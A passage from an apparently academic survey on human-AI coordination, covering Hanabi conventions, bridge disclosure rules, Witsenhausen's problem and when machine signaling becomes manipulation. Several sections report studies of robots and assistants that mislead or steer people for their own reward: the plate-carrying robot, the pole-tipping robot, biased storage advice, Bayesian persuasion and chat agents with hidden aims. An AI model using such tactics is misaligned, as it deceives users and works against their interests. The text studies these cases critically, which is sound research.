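*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger test, using stand-ins for human players trained on more than 100,000 two-player games from the website hanab.live. The level-4 agent averaged 21.04 points with these stand-ins, compared with 13.91 for Other-Play and 10.16 for self-play. The stand-ins score 22.76 with each other. The level-4 agent was trained without human games, yet it also beat the methods that learned from the challenge's limited set of them. The stand-ins are programs, though, so they don't get tired or annoyed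 as human players can.

### What people read into a partner's moves

Scores don't capture everything people want from a partner. In 2021, Siu and colleagues found that people preferred rule-based Hanabi partners to learned ones even though the scores were similar (as reported in *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026).

Fukushima and colleagues measured how far people read beyond the literal content of hints. For every card played, they computed the exact probability that it would fail, given only the hints and the visible cards, and compared it with what happened. In games between two people, these probabilities predicted a failure rate of 31.4%, but the actual rate was 5.3%.

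They applied the same measure to 2,040 older games in which 228 people played with one of three rule-based programs. Two of these choose hints according to what they want the person to do. The third, called Outer, gives informative hints without considering how the person will respond:

| Partner | Predicted failures | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|
| Full (also interprets the person's hints) | 38.5% | 14.4% |
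| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% |

Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the whole hand than those of the other two. But when people played a card right after one of its hints, the play failed 30.8% of the time, compared with about 8% for the others. People seem to treat a hint as a suggestion to act, so a partner that gives hints only as information misleads them by accident.

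People also acted on signals that may not have been there. When people partnered with a program played a card that no hint had touched, they failed 84.3% of the time, compared with the 72.2% predicted from the hints' literal meaning. In human pairs, such plays failed 22.3% of the time, compared with a predicted 68.5%. People may have carried over habits that work with human partners, which is the mistake shown as 9.70 in the table above. The measure can't prove this, and two very active participants made about half of all the plays with programs.

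The trained agents lack some human conventions. In a "finesse", a player hints about one card to get their partner to play a different one. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) found that people who played an unhinted card right after a color hint about another card failed only 5.7% of the time, compared with the 69.6% predicted from the hint's literal meaning. Even a level-5 Off-Belief agent almost never makes this play. Its training starts from the literal content of each hint, and it apparently never learns to read a hint about one card as a cue to play another. The people in these games come from a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so casual players would probably read less into a hint.

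### Language models and the "natural" code

Language models don't always share human defaults, even though they learned from human writing. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, gave several models the game with the cat and the dog. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean "cat", though it noted in its written reasoning that either choice was arbitrary. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the natural meaning was "dog".

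Models that wrote complete strategies as code often tried to break the tie by alphabetical order. But some matched "cat" with "on", treating both as first alphabetically, while others counted "off" as 0 and matched it with "cat". In German, the order of the animals is reversed because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

GPT-5.2 removed the barrier about 75% of the time. When the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, the rate fell to about 5%, and it turned the light on whichever animal it saw. More capable models weren't reliably better. The small Qwen3-14B nearly always removed the barrier, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2.

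Hayler and colleagues gave the models a shared written principle of avoiding any signal that they could replace with a different, equivalent one. This helped the models, which then consistently chose 5, the safe choice, but it made them too cautious in games where partners could have built up a convention as they played.

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models at Hanabi, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best averaged about 15 points, against more than 20 for expert humans. When two different models played together, their score was between what each achieved with copies of itself. Self-play agents do far worse when paired with a different agent, because their scores depend on private codes.

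### Disclosing the code

Private codes have been an issue in contract bridge for decades. Two partnerships compete, and partners may communicate only through their bids and the cards they play. A bid commits the pair to winning a number of tricks, but it can also carry an artificial meaning. For example, after an opening bid of one no-trump, many pairs use "two clubs" to ask about the opener's hearts and spades, regardless of how many clubs the bidder holds.

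The Laws of Duplicate Bridge permit such codes but require each pair to disclose them to its opponents. Players list their main agreements on a card, and an opponent can ask what a bid means. The bidder's partner usually answers, explaining the agreement without revealing any cards. A player may depart from the agreement as long as their partner doesn't expect it any more than the opponents do. If a player keeps making the same departure, their partner will come to expect it, and the pair must then disclose it too.

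This last rule also fits trained agents, since their conventions arise from repeated play without anyone stating them. But a neural network has no partner who can explain the convention, so somebody has to extract it. Fukushima and Puphal's results suggest that this is sometimes feasible. A single situation, playing a card right after a color hint about it, accounts for 75% of the level-5 agent's advantage over the literal prediction. Most of the agent's hidden code is therefore the convention that a color hint means the card is playable.

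Disclosure also requires a reader who can use the explanation. Dizdarević and colleagues gave the language model DeepSeek-R1 a description of the conventions behind their human data. Its average score with one human-like partner rose from 5.43 to 9.91, less than half of what the level-4 agent achieved without any description. With two such partners, its average barely changed, from 14.38 to 14.62. They tested the model on only 100 games, and it dates from early 2025, but people who skim a manual may have similar trouble. Most users of an assistive arm also lack the desire to win that leads bridge players to study their opponents' methods.

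### How much performance does readability cost?

One could object that readable policies lose too much performance. Removing the barrier yields half of what a shared code would, and level-1 play in Hanabi scores 13% less than level-4 play. Fukushima and Puphal also removed conventions from a trained agent. When they stopped a level-5 agent from playing a card immediately after a color hint about it, the average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07, and much of the hint's lost meaning reappeared one turn later. Forbidding the agent from playing any card known only by color lowered the score by 5.77 points. Agents that could retrain would probably lose less.

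These losses mostly affect partners who will work together for a long time, because strangers could not have reached the higher score. The level-4 results also show that a policy can be compatible with separately trained partners and lose almost none of its score, although that doesn't make it readable to people.

In Witsenhausen's problem, the most readable codes keep most of the benefit of the best known policy, which uses ten sloped steps to lower the cost from 0.96 to 0.167. A code with just two positions achieves 75% of that improvement. "Move to the nearest multiple of 7 centimeters" achieves 98% of it, and a person can remember the rule after hearing it once. This rule is also safer than +4/−4 when the parties fail to coordinate, because the pushes are shorter and the arm's corrections stay closer to its readings. The cost is about 1.13 instead of 1.31 if the person follows the rule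 but the arm doesn't expect it, and about 5.1 instead of 9.7 if the arm expects it but the person does nothing.

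## When does signaling become manipulation?

A signal can be easy to read and still work against the reader's interests. A shared objective rules out the worst cases, because a team member gains nothing by leaving the other worse off. But an AI system's reward function may differ from what its user wants, and the system can then easily steer a user who takes its actions at face value.

### One plate or two?

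*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) studies this problem with a game about setting a table. There is time for two trips to the kitchen. On each trip, either the robot or the person can bring up to two plates. Both get 1 point for every plate on the table at the end, whoever carried it. Carrying u plates on one trip lowers the robot's score by θ_r u² and the person's by θ_h u². The robot's software has both θ_r and θ_h, while the person knows only θ_h.

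Let θ_r be 0.2 and θ_h be 0.25. On a single trip, two plates are worth 2 − 4θ_r to the robot and one plate is worth 1 − θ_r. Two are therefore better if θ_r is below 1/3, and one is better if it is between 1/3 and 1. If the person knows θ_r, Losey and Sadigh assume that the robot does all the carrying. It brings two plates twice, for these payoffs:

- robot: 4 − 2 × 0.2 × 4 = 2.4
- person: 4

Now suppose the person doesn't know θ_r and is what Losey and Sadigh call a trusting human. Such a person learns from the robot's actions but assumes that the robot behaves as it would if they already knew θ_r. If the robot brings only one plate, the person concludes that θ_r must be above 1/3 and fetches two plates on the second trip. The payoffs become:

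- robot: 3 − 0.2 = 2.8
- person: 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2

The robot gains 0.4, the person loses 2, and the table is one plate short. The robot's software found the actions with the highest reward, given a model of how the person learns, and those actions misled the person even though nobody programmed the robot to do so.

### When the person expects a trick

A fully rational person would ask which robots gain by bringing one plate. A robot that gets help this way scores 3 − θ_r, and one that does all the carrying scores 4 − 8θ_r. The trick therefore raises the robot's score whenever θ_r is above 1/7. A rational person who sees one plate concludes only that θ_r is between 1/7 and 1.

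Whether this caution helps depends on what the person believed beforehand. If all values from 0 to 1.5 seemed equally likely, the rational person's estimate is now 4/7 and the trusting person's is 2/3. Both estimates are above 1/3, so in Losey and Sadigh's solution each person fetches two plates. The rational person's estimate is right on average across all the robots that would bring one plate, but wrong for this robot, which the person can't tell apart from the many others that find plates hard to carry.

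If low values seem much more likely from the start, the rational person's estimate ends up at 0.22. One plate isn't enough to convince them that the robot needs help, so the robot does best to bring all four. The trusting person's estimate rises to 0.43, and they still fetch two. With these beliefs, taking the robot's action at face value halves the person's payoff.

The example depends on a tie. At θ_h = 0.25, a trusting person gets 1 point from the second trip whether they fetch two plates or let the robot bring one more. Losey and Sadigh break the tie by assuming that both parties expect the same division of labor. A trusting person who found plates slightly easier to carry would have a definite reason to fetch them.

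### Pulling the table the wrong way

Misleading actions can also benefit both parties. Losey and Sadigh simulated a robot and a person pushing a table toward a goal for 10 seconds. Each party tried to minimize a combination of its own effort and the table's final error. The simulated person didn't know how heavily the robot weighted effort and revised an estimate of that weight after every push.

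A robot that planned for a trusting person began by pulling the table away from the goal. The person concluded that the robot put a high weight on effort and took over most of the work. Both the robot's cost and the person's cost were lower than with two other strategies, in which the robot always pushed toward the goal.

Losey and Sadigh call the pull misleading, but the simulated people started with estimates between 0.05 and 0.15, while the true weight averaged 5, so they expected far more help than they would get. Raising their estimate corrected an error, at least at first, which may be why they benefited too. When the simulated person didn't learn from the robot's actions, the pull was wasted effort and the robot could do worse than with the other strategies.

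In a user study, ten volunteers aged 18 to 29 used a keyboard to balance a simulated pole on a cart. They completed five trials with a robot that always helped and five with one that tipped the pole at the start to get them to take over. With the second robot, people controlled the cart for a significantly larger share of the time (p < 0.001), but the pole stayed upright for less of it (p < 0.05). They also rated both robots on seven-point scales:

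| | Robot that always helped | Robot that tipped the pole |
|---|---|---|
| I understood what the robot wanted to achieve | 5.45 | 5.05 |
| The robot's goal was to keep the pole upright | 5.60 | 3.45 |
| I adapted to the robot over time | 3.75 | 5.10 |

People felt they understood the second robot about as well as the first (the difference wasn't statistically significant), yet they were much less likely to think it was trying to keep the pole upright, which it was. This score somewhat overstates their error, because it also includes answers about whether the robot's objective differed from the participant's. It partly did, since the robot's reward counted how much the person took part.

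### What a biased assistant can convey

The same problem arises with explicit verbal messages. Economists call messages that have no direct effect on anyone's payoff "cheap talk." In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyzed what such messages can convey when the sender and the receiver want different things.

Suppose an assistant has worked out that a user needs θ gigabytes of storage, where every value from 0 to 100 was equally likely beforehand. The user wants to buy exactly θ. The assistant's reward is highest if the user buys θ + 10, perhaps because its maker earns a commission. Each loses the square of the difference between the amount bought and their preferred amount.

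An exact report can't work here. If the user bought whatever amount the assistant named, the assistant would do best to name θ + 10. A user who knew this would subtract 10, so the assistant would do best to add 20, and so on without end.

A vague message stops this escalation. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) works out this case on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to 0 to 100 GB here. The assistant reports only whether θ is below or above 30 GB, and the user buys the middle of the reported range, 15 or 65 GB. At θ = 30, the assistant would like the user to buy 40 GB, which is equally far from 15 and 65. It prefers 15 for smaller θ and 65 for larger θ, so it never gains by sending the wrong message. The user's average squared error is 308, compared with 833 without a message.

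Sobel and Crawford proved that in equilibrium, the sender only ever reveals which interval contains the true value. The intervals can be finer when the sender's and receiver's goals are closer. If the assistant's bias is 5 gigabytes instead of 10, three intervals are possible, with boundaries near 13 and 47, and the error falls to 159. At a bias of 25 or more, the assistant can't convey anything.

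A slightly unreliable channel can reduce the average error. In the example with a bias of 10, Blume and colleagues replace the message with a random one in 1 of 126 cases. The message for the lowest values might now be an error, so the user responds by buying 10 gigabytes even though the interval runs only from 0 to 4. This purchase is closer to what the assistant's reward favors, and it makes a third interval possible. The average error falls from 308 to 300.

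A binding promise helps far more. *Quadratic Multi-Dimensional Signaling Games and Affine Equilibria* (Sarıtaş, Yüksel and Gezici, 2015) studies a sender that announces its policy and can't depart from it. The user's best purchase is the average value of θ given the message. The assistant's expected loss is then the user's expected squared error plus 10² = 100, and no policy can change the 100, so the assistant does best to reveal θ exactly. Its bias is unchanged, but it can no longer gain by secretly adding to the number. This conclusion depends on the fixed bias and the quadratic loss, and a later example shows how a committed sender can be much less helpful.

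A sender can still be truthful about some things when its goals partly conflict with the receiver's. Sarıtaş and colleagues give an example with two quantities, where the parties disagree about only one. The sender can report the other exactly because it has no reason to distort it.

### An escalation with a joystick

Sarıtaş and colleagues also add noise and a penalty for effort, which makes the message much like a joystick push. Suppose θ is the center of a coaster that only the person can see. As in the first joystick example, θ has a variance of 4, the tremor has a variance of 1 and the effort weight is 0.01. The software's reward is highest when it sets the cup down in the center, but the person would like it 1 centimeter farther to the right.

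In the equilibrium with proportional policies plus a constant, the person pushes by about 2.18θ + 43.6. The software subtracts the 43.6, so the cup lands as close to the center as it would if the two agreed. If the person stopped adding the constant, the software would still subtract it and set the cup down much too far to the left. The disagreement leaves the software's expected squared error at 0.2 but raises the person's cost from 0.39 to 20.39. If the software ignored the joystick, the person's cost would be 5.

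This makes it hard to tell from a signal's size whether it is manipulative. The person in this example exaggerates enormously without misleading anyone, while the plate robot misleads its human partner by doing slightly less than it could.

### Two reasons for a coarse signal

The storage assistant's two messages resemble the +4/−4 code in Witsenhausen's problem, but the reason for using them is different. The person and the arm need that code only because the arm's sensor is noisy. The storage assistant has a perfect channel, but it sends coarse messages because the user would have no reason to believe more precise ones.

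Evenly spaced positions work well in Witsenhausen's problem, but in the storage example each interval is wider than the one below it by four times the bias, so the two intervals are 30 and 70 gigabytes wide.

A designer who sees a machine send coarse signals could therefore give it more room to communicate. An assistant that shares the user's goals, like the one in an earlier section that filtered a software list, would then convey more, while a biased assistant would still convey only "below 30" or "above 30", even with unlimited text. This check can't settle every case, since an assistant may also keep messages short because people misread long ones.

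### Four criteria for manipulation

Conflicting goals create opportunities for manipulation, but manipulation is hard to define. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) organizes the existing definitions around four criteria.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward during training. Pfeffer and Gal use "manipulation" in a similar technical sense, and their test would detect such an incentive in a robot arm that earns reward whenever the joystick is at rest. But a system may never learn to act on the incentive, and a system without it may still influence people by chance.

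Intent distinguishes a systematic pattern from an accident. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if one can understand it as planning how its behavior will affect some objective. They don't mean that the system has a mind, and they hold designers responsible either way. Researchers don't agree on how to detect such planning inside a neural network, which makes this definition hard to apply.

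Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behavior, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness. Influence that people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. But a person can be unaware of many things, such as the system's training, its decision rule or its existence, and no general rule determines which of these matter.

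According to one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. Applying this definition to a recommender system requires choosing what to compare the system with. The alternative could be a random feed, a competitor's feed or no feed at all, and people's opinions would change in all three cases.

Carroll and colleagues report broad agreement that a deceiver intends to cause a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation, because people can also manipulate with the truth. For example, someone who doesn't want a friend to board a plane can mention real plane crashes. The plate robot makes no false statement either, since it did bring only one plate.

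*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) describes a test for intention that doesn't require looking inside the system. Roughly, a system intends an outcome if it would be willing to act differently once that outcome was guaranteed. If the person were certain to fetch two plates on the second trip, the robot would do better to bring two plates on the first, for a payoff of 3.2 instead of 2.8. It brings one plate only because of how the person will respond, so by this test it intends the person's help.

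### Must manipulation be hidden?

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation must be covert. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines online manipulation as covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that manipulation is sometimes overt. The tactics listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* support Klenk's objection, because they include nagging and threatening to sulk, which work only if the other person notices them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes the middle position that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation, but relying on it can backfire.

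Two other accounts don't need it. One, Robert Noggle's, defines manipulation as trickery. As *Interpersonal Manipulation* summarizes it, a manipulator tries to get people to violate what the manipulator thinks are the norms for beliefs, desires or emotions. This definition fits someone who plays on a fear they know is exaggerated. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Noggle's account the most significant of its type. But it depends on the manipulator's own standards, and it is unclear what those would be for a robot arm.

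Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation* defines manipulation by indifference. Influence is manipulative if it isn't explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the other person. The manipulator may plan carefully and use whatever works. This account is easier to apply to machines because it requires showing only how training selected a machine's movements, not that the machine has beliefs or standards. For example, a robot arm trained to minimize joystick use moves decisively because people then let go, whether or not it is heading for the object they want. The account may be too broad, though. A robot that swerves to keep its distance from a pedestrian also influences where they walk without trying to give them reasons.

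### A robot that guides people by its path

In *Visual Proactivity*, Bo, Bejarano and colleagues (2026) tested a milder kind of influence. Thirty people each carried an object toward one of four goals, where a robot met them to take it. The robot predicted which goal the person was heading for. If another goal was closer to the robot, it steered toward a point between the two to suggest a change of plan. If the person kept going, the robot could slow down and ask them to choose. The researchers told participants that the robot would use different navigation strategies but not what those strategies were.

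In 54% of the trials to the two inner goals, people set out for an outer goal and then switched to one nearer the robot without the robot saying anything. In another 30%, the robot gave way and went to the person's predicted goal, and in the remaining 16%, it asked. Bo and colleagues report these percentages only for the guiding robot, so some people might have switched without its guidance.

Participants rated the guiding robot higher than two non-guiding versions for proposing good solutions, although its trials took 8.3 seconds longer on average. One participant could see the robot's movements from the start but didn't understand their purpose at first. They thought that the robot was going to the wrong place, then "realized it was guiding me by its movements".

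### Four cases compared

We can compare the guiding robot with the plate robot and two assistants from an earlier section. One assistant removed incompatible software from a list. The other falsely displayed a computer as a GPU machine to learn which type the user preferred.

| | Filtered list | False choice | One plate | Guiding robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Built in by the designers |
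| Intent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Built in by the designers |
| Covert | Yes, unless the user knows about the filter | Yes | Yes | At first |
| Harm to the person | None in the model | Sometimes the wrong brand, but better help later | Payoff falls from 4 to 2 | Unclear |
| Works through a false belief | No | Yes, if the user is naive | Yes, if the person is trusting | No |
| Reveals reasons for the person's choice | Yes | No | No | In part |

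Incentive and intent don't separate the four cases, because someone planned the influence in all of them. If covertness were the only test, the filtered list would count as manipulation, even though it helps the user find a version that works. The false choice would pass a test based only on harm, because it raises the total payoff if the user can't state a preference. The last two criteria match most people's likely reactions better, because both classify the false choice and the single plate as manipulation, but not the filtered list.

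The assistant's list could become coercive if the assistant had a different reward. Carroll and colleagues note that a search engine that hides results to serve its own objectives has coercive power over people who rely on it. The assistant's filter would be coercive in the same way if it removed every version that didn't earn the assistant's maker a fee.

### Would the influence survive disclosure?

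A simpler test is whether the influence would still work if the person knew the machine's policy. The filtered list passes, because an informed user picks from it just as a naive one does. The guiding robot probably passes too, since it can make the same suggestion in words. However, Bo and colleagues didn't test people who knew its strategy in advance.

But the false choice also passes, because even an informed user does best to pick the type they prefer. The single plate passes if the person started with uniform beliefs, even though their payoff is half what it would be if they knew θ_r. A person can know the policy without knowing the fact it conceals, and telling them that θ_r was 0.2 would end the influence at once.

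Economists study an even clearer case under the name Bayesian persuasion. Suppose 30% of software updates are good for a user and the rest are bad. Installing a good update is worth 1 to the user, and installing a bad one is worth −1. Without advice, the user installs nothing. An assistant rewarded for each installation publicly commits to recommending every good update and three in seven of the bad ones. Half of the recommended updates are then good, so the user has no reason to refuse them. The user installs 60% of all updates, but their average payoff is still 0, compared with 0.3 under honest advice. The user gains nothing from the assistant's information, even though they know the policy exactly and hold calibrated beliefs.

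A signal that passes the test may therefore still be manipulative, but failure is a strong warning because the influence then depends on the person not knowing the policy. In the plate game with the second set of beliefs, for example, a person who understands what the robot is doing stops helping.

Carroll and colleagues' distinction between persuasion and coercion suggests also asking whether the person would agree to the policy if they knew about it and the alternatives. A user would probably accept the filtered list. They might accept the false choice if they had no other way to reveal their preference, but not if they could type it. Nobody in the person's position would choose the robot that brings a single plate over one that brings four. Asking both questions sorts the cases better than asking either alone, though a designer who only imagines what users would agree to may guess wrong.

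### Chat assistants with hidden aims

According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), Shen and colleagues found that AI agents pursuing hidden incentives measurably shifted users' beliefs in ordinary conversations about advice. That paper adapts their manipulative agent and examines whether an interface that exposes the agent's tactics during the conversation can counter the shift.

These experiments measure short-term changes, partly because researchers have to avoid doing lasting harm to participants. The researchers also give the agent its hidden aim, so the experiments can't show how often ordinary training would produce one. And the agents influence people through words, so the results may not carry over to a robot's movements, which people may not realize are signals.

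Carroll and colleagues explain how training could produce manipulation that nobody intended. A language model can imitate manipulative passages in its training data. If developers then train it to win human raters' approval, it has an incentive to get that approval by any means, such as sounding authoritative when it is wrong. A recommender system that optimizes engagement over months has more opportunities to change its users than one that optimizes the next click. Social media companies have had to push angry and clickbait posts down in their rankings. This is only weak evidence that recommender systems learned to exploit their users, because such posts may also spread because of what people choose to write and share.

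### Can misleading someone be good for them?

Losey and Sadigh present their robot as potentially useful. In rehabilitation, a robot that helps too much leaves the patient too little practice, and one that seems less able or less willing could get them to do more of the work. Users of an assistive arm who let go of the joystick as soon as the arm moves decisively might pay more attention if it sometimes hesitated.

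Influence on people can't be wrong in itself. Carroll and colleagues mention software that chooses the order of math exercises, which would be useless if it had no effect on what students believe. They also mention organ donation, where many more people register when they have to opt out than when they have to opt in, because most stay with the default.

However, the evidence for the rehabilitation robot is thin. The pole-balancing study measured how much people took part but not whether they learned, and it tested young volunteers rather than patients. They did worse at the task while the robot was making them work harder. A longer study would have to show that patients recover better with this robot, and better than they would with one that openly reduces its help.

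A rehabilitation robot that holds back may help a patient without giving them a false belief. A therapist can tell the patient that the robot will hold back today so that their arm gets more exercise. Carroll and colleagues point out that people can consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics. A patient could likewise agree in advance to a robot that sometimes holds back without announcing it each time. If the method works only on patients who never agreed to it, the designer is overriding their judgment about their own treatment, even if they benefit.

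Good intentions don't rule out manipulation either. *The Dark Side of Digital Influence* warns that well-meaning influencers can become manipulative without noticing. A designer who rewards a robot for involving the patient has to decide how much involvement is good for a tired patient, and the robot will pursue that level just as persistently if the designer chose badly. The patient can't tell from the robot's behavior whether it is holding back to help them recover or to save its battery.

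Once people learn that capable robots sometimes bring only one plate to get help, they also have reason to doubt any other robot that brings one. They may then not help a robot that really can't carry two.

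## What can a designer change?

A designer can share more data between the parties, add a channel for explicit communication, limit the policies that training may choose from, or change the machine's reward. The first three can help a team whose members misread each other. If the machine gains by misleading its user, the designer has to change its reward.

### Sharing data on a schedule

When everyone already has the data behind the actions they observe, the information structure is partially nested and signaling has no value. But sharing all data continuously may use too much bandwidth or attention, so a designer has to decide what to send and when.

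*Joint Communication-Control Strategy Optimization with Partially Nested Information Structures* (You and Zhang, 2026) treats the choice of what data to send and the choice of control policies as a single problem. In the paper, a team controls a linear system with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. The team members always share some data under a baseline arrangement, and at each step each member can send more of its data at an added communication cost. The team minimizes the sum of the control and communication costs.

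Their main theorem covers schedules fixed in advance, such as "send the camera reading every third step". If the baseline is already partially nested, every such schedule keeps it that way, and linear control policies are optimal, provided that two conditions hold:

- The parties never share records of actions that have no effect on the system.
- Any action that does affect the system shows up in at least one other party's next observation.

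A disconnected motor shows why it matters which actions the parties share. Suppose a second robot can read an exact log of the arm's commands. The arm could command the disconnected motor to turn by a thousandth of the glass's position, and the second robot could multiply the logged command by a thousand to recover the position. A millionth would work just as well and take less effort. The team could always choose a smaller fraction, so no best policy exists. You and Zhang prove that without this condition, a team may have no optimal policy or only a nonlinear one.

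For a fixed schedule, the designer can find the best linear policies by solving Riccati equations backward from the last step, as engineers already do for single controllers. Each party's action is a weighted sum of its own private data and the estimate that everyone can compute from the shared data. The designer then has to compare schedules. With one yes-or-no decision per step, there are 1,024 schedules for ten steps and more than a million for twenty.

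The baseline has to be partially nested from the start because sending the missing messages may add more cost than it removes. In Witsenhausen's problem, telling the arm the starting position x would remove the whole cost, which is 0.167 with the best known policies. If sending that message adds more than 0.167, the team does better without it and still faces the original nonlinear problem. A designer who considered only linear policies would accept an added cost of up to 0.96, almost six times what the message saves.

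*Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, by Liu and colleagues, covers tasks with a finite number of states and actions. "Quasi-classical" is another term for partially nested. Nesting alone doesn't make these tasks tractable, because even a team that shares all its information faces a PSPACE-hard problem, one at least as hard as any that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Liu and colleagues therefore also assume that the team's combined observations are informative, so that different beliefs about the state predict noticeably different observations. Under some further conditions, they find near-optimal policies for several types of team in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

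One of these conditions is very restrictive, because the parties must decide what to send using only information they all have. If private information influences the decision, sending or not sending is itself a signal, and the problem becomes NP-hard. The arm may send its camera picture every second, but it may not choose when to send one based on whether the camera has detected a glass. This rules out an ordinary alarm, because the user can infer from its silence that the path is clear.

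A designer should keep the alarm anyway, because the theorem limits what an algorithm can guarantee in general and people already know what an alarm means. The larger problem with sharing data is that users may not look at the data or know how the arm's policy uses them. Extra messages can also make an AI defer less often, as an earlier section showed.

### Adding a channel

John Doyle doubted that Witsenhausen's counterexample was relevant and asked why engineers wouldn't simply install a communication channel between the two controllers. In *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* (2010), Grover and Sahai agree that linear policies are optimal if the channel is extremely fast, perfectly reliable and unlimited in capacity. But real channels don't meet these conditions, and Martins showed in 2006 that nonlinear policies can then beat linear ones, in some cases without using the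 channel.

The standard case with σ = 5 and k = 0.2 illustrates this. Suppose the channel gives the arm side information, a second reading of the starting position x with noise variance 1. If the person keeps a fraction t of the original distance, the cost of the best linear response is

(1 − t)² + t²/(t² + 1.04).

The lowest value is about 0.41, at t ≈ 0.69. The +4/−4 code has a loss below 0.3742 even if the arm ignores the second reading, and the best known policy achieves 0.167. Linear policies would match 0.167 only if the noise variance of the second reading fell to about 0.24.

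A team does better still if it uses both the channel and the gripper's position. In *Implicit and explicit communication in decentralized control*, Grover and Sahai work out how to divide the information between the two. They write the gripper's position as a string of binary digits. The arm can read the leading digits through the noise, so the channel should carry only the digits that the noise corrupts. The person removes the last digits by pushing the gripper to an agreed position. Martins's policy instead sent the position itself over the channel, which largely repeated what the arm could already read.

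Suppose the agreed positions are 4 centimeters apart and alternate between red and blue. The person moves the gripper to the nearest one and sends its color, which takes one bit. The arm then picks the nearest position of that color. Positions of the same color are 8 centimeters apart, so the arm makes a mistake only if the noise exceeds 4 centimeters. Effort adds 0.053 to the cost and mistakes add 0.004, totaling 0.057, compared with 0.186 with positions 7 centimeters apart and no channel. With two bits and four colors, the positions can be 2 centimeters apart and the cost falls to 0.017. A bit that meant "left" or "right" would be nearly worthless, because the arm can already tell which side the gripper is on unless it is close to the middle.

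Grover and Sahai call this method binning. As the spread of starting positions and the power of the channel grow together, binning outperforms Martins's policy by a factor that grows without limit. When each party handles a very long list of numbers, the cost of binning is less than 8 times a lower bound, whatever the channel's capacity. For a single number, they have such a guarantee only for each fixed capacity, and the factor grows without limit as the capacity increases.

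Binning also makes the team depend on the channel. If the color is lost and the arm goes to the nearest position of either color, the cost rises from 0.057 to 0.78. That is about four times the cost of using the 7-centimeter positions without a channel. If the color is wrong, the arm misses by 4 centimeters. The person also has to look at the gripper to know what "blue" means.

A designer can follow the principle without the code by using words for what the motion can't show. When the motion bends wide to the left, for example, "glass in front of the cup" tells the user why, while "going left" only repeats what the user can see. This fits Cohen and colleagues' finding that adding matching signals to speech or text did not make viewers more accurate.

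### How much should an AI disclose to a team?

When goals differ, the information one party sends can affect how honestly the others reply. In *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams*, Sinchaisri and Wang (2026) study two regional managers and an AI assistant that shares the company's goals. Each manager knows whether their region needs more or less activity, and privately favors a stronger or weaker response than the company does. The assistant has a forecast θ of how large the response should be. It publishes some or all of the forecast, collects a report from each manager and forwards both reports unchanged. Each manager then acts, trying to stay close to both their own target and the other manager's action.

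In one of the paper's examples, coordination has a weight of 0.2. A moderate manager's target is θ − 1 and an aggressive manager's is θ + 1. On average, a report moves the other manager's action by a sixth of the reported target. If the assistant publishes a forecast of 1.3 for θ, a moderate manager has a target of 0.3 and wants the other manager's action to move by the same amount. An honest report moves it by only 0.05, while posing as an aggressive manager, with a target of 2.3, moves it by 0.38, which is closer to 0.3. At a forecast of 1.1, the moderate manager's target is 0.1, and honesty is better because it moves the other manager's action by 0.02, which is closer to the target than the 0.35 from posing as aggressive. The two reports are equally good at a forecast of 1.2.

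The company can therefore gain by having the assistant sometimes give a less precise forecast. If all values from 1.01 to 1.35 are equally likely, the best policy is to publish the exact value unless it is between about 1.10 and 1.30, in which case the assistant gives only this range. The average value in the range is 1.2, so moderate managers do equally well by lying or being honest. The designer can make honesty the better choice for them by moving the range down slightly.

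If the weight on coordination is above √2 − 1 (about 0.41), the company no longer wants to encourage managers to report their preferences, because each would accommodate the other's private preferences too much. The assistant should then publish the full forecast, and the managers should report only local conditions.

In this model, blurring the forecast adds very little when all managers want to move in the same direction as the company. With a coordination weight of 0.3 and forecasts between 1 and 2, publishing the full forecast reduces the company's loss by about 3.3%, and blurring it optimally reduces the loss by another 0.07%. The gains are larger when some managers want to move in the opposite direction and coordination matters a lot. At a weight of 0.9, a designed disclosure policy reduces the company's loss by about 4.9% compared with full disclosure, but it increases the managers'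 average loss by about 3.7%, which would give employees good reason to reject such an assistant.

The timing of disclosure matters too. Suppose forecasts run from 0 to 2 and the assistant says only whether the value is in the upper or lower half. If moderate managers hear "lower half" before they report, they expect a forecast of 0.5. Their target then points in the opposite direction from the company's, so they misreport even their local conditions. If they report first, they have to consider both halves, and honesty is better on average. An assistive arm could likewise let the user indicate a goal before it shows its own guess.

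### Choosing among readable policies

A designer can also accept some loss of performance and search only among policies that people can follow. The loss depends on which policies the designer counts as readable. In Witsenhausen's problem, the loss is large for linear policies but very small for policies that use evenly spaced positions, which also leave the designer only one number to adjust.

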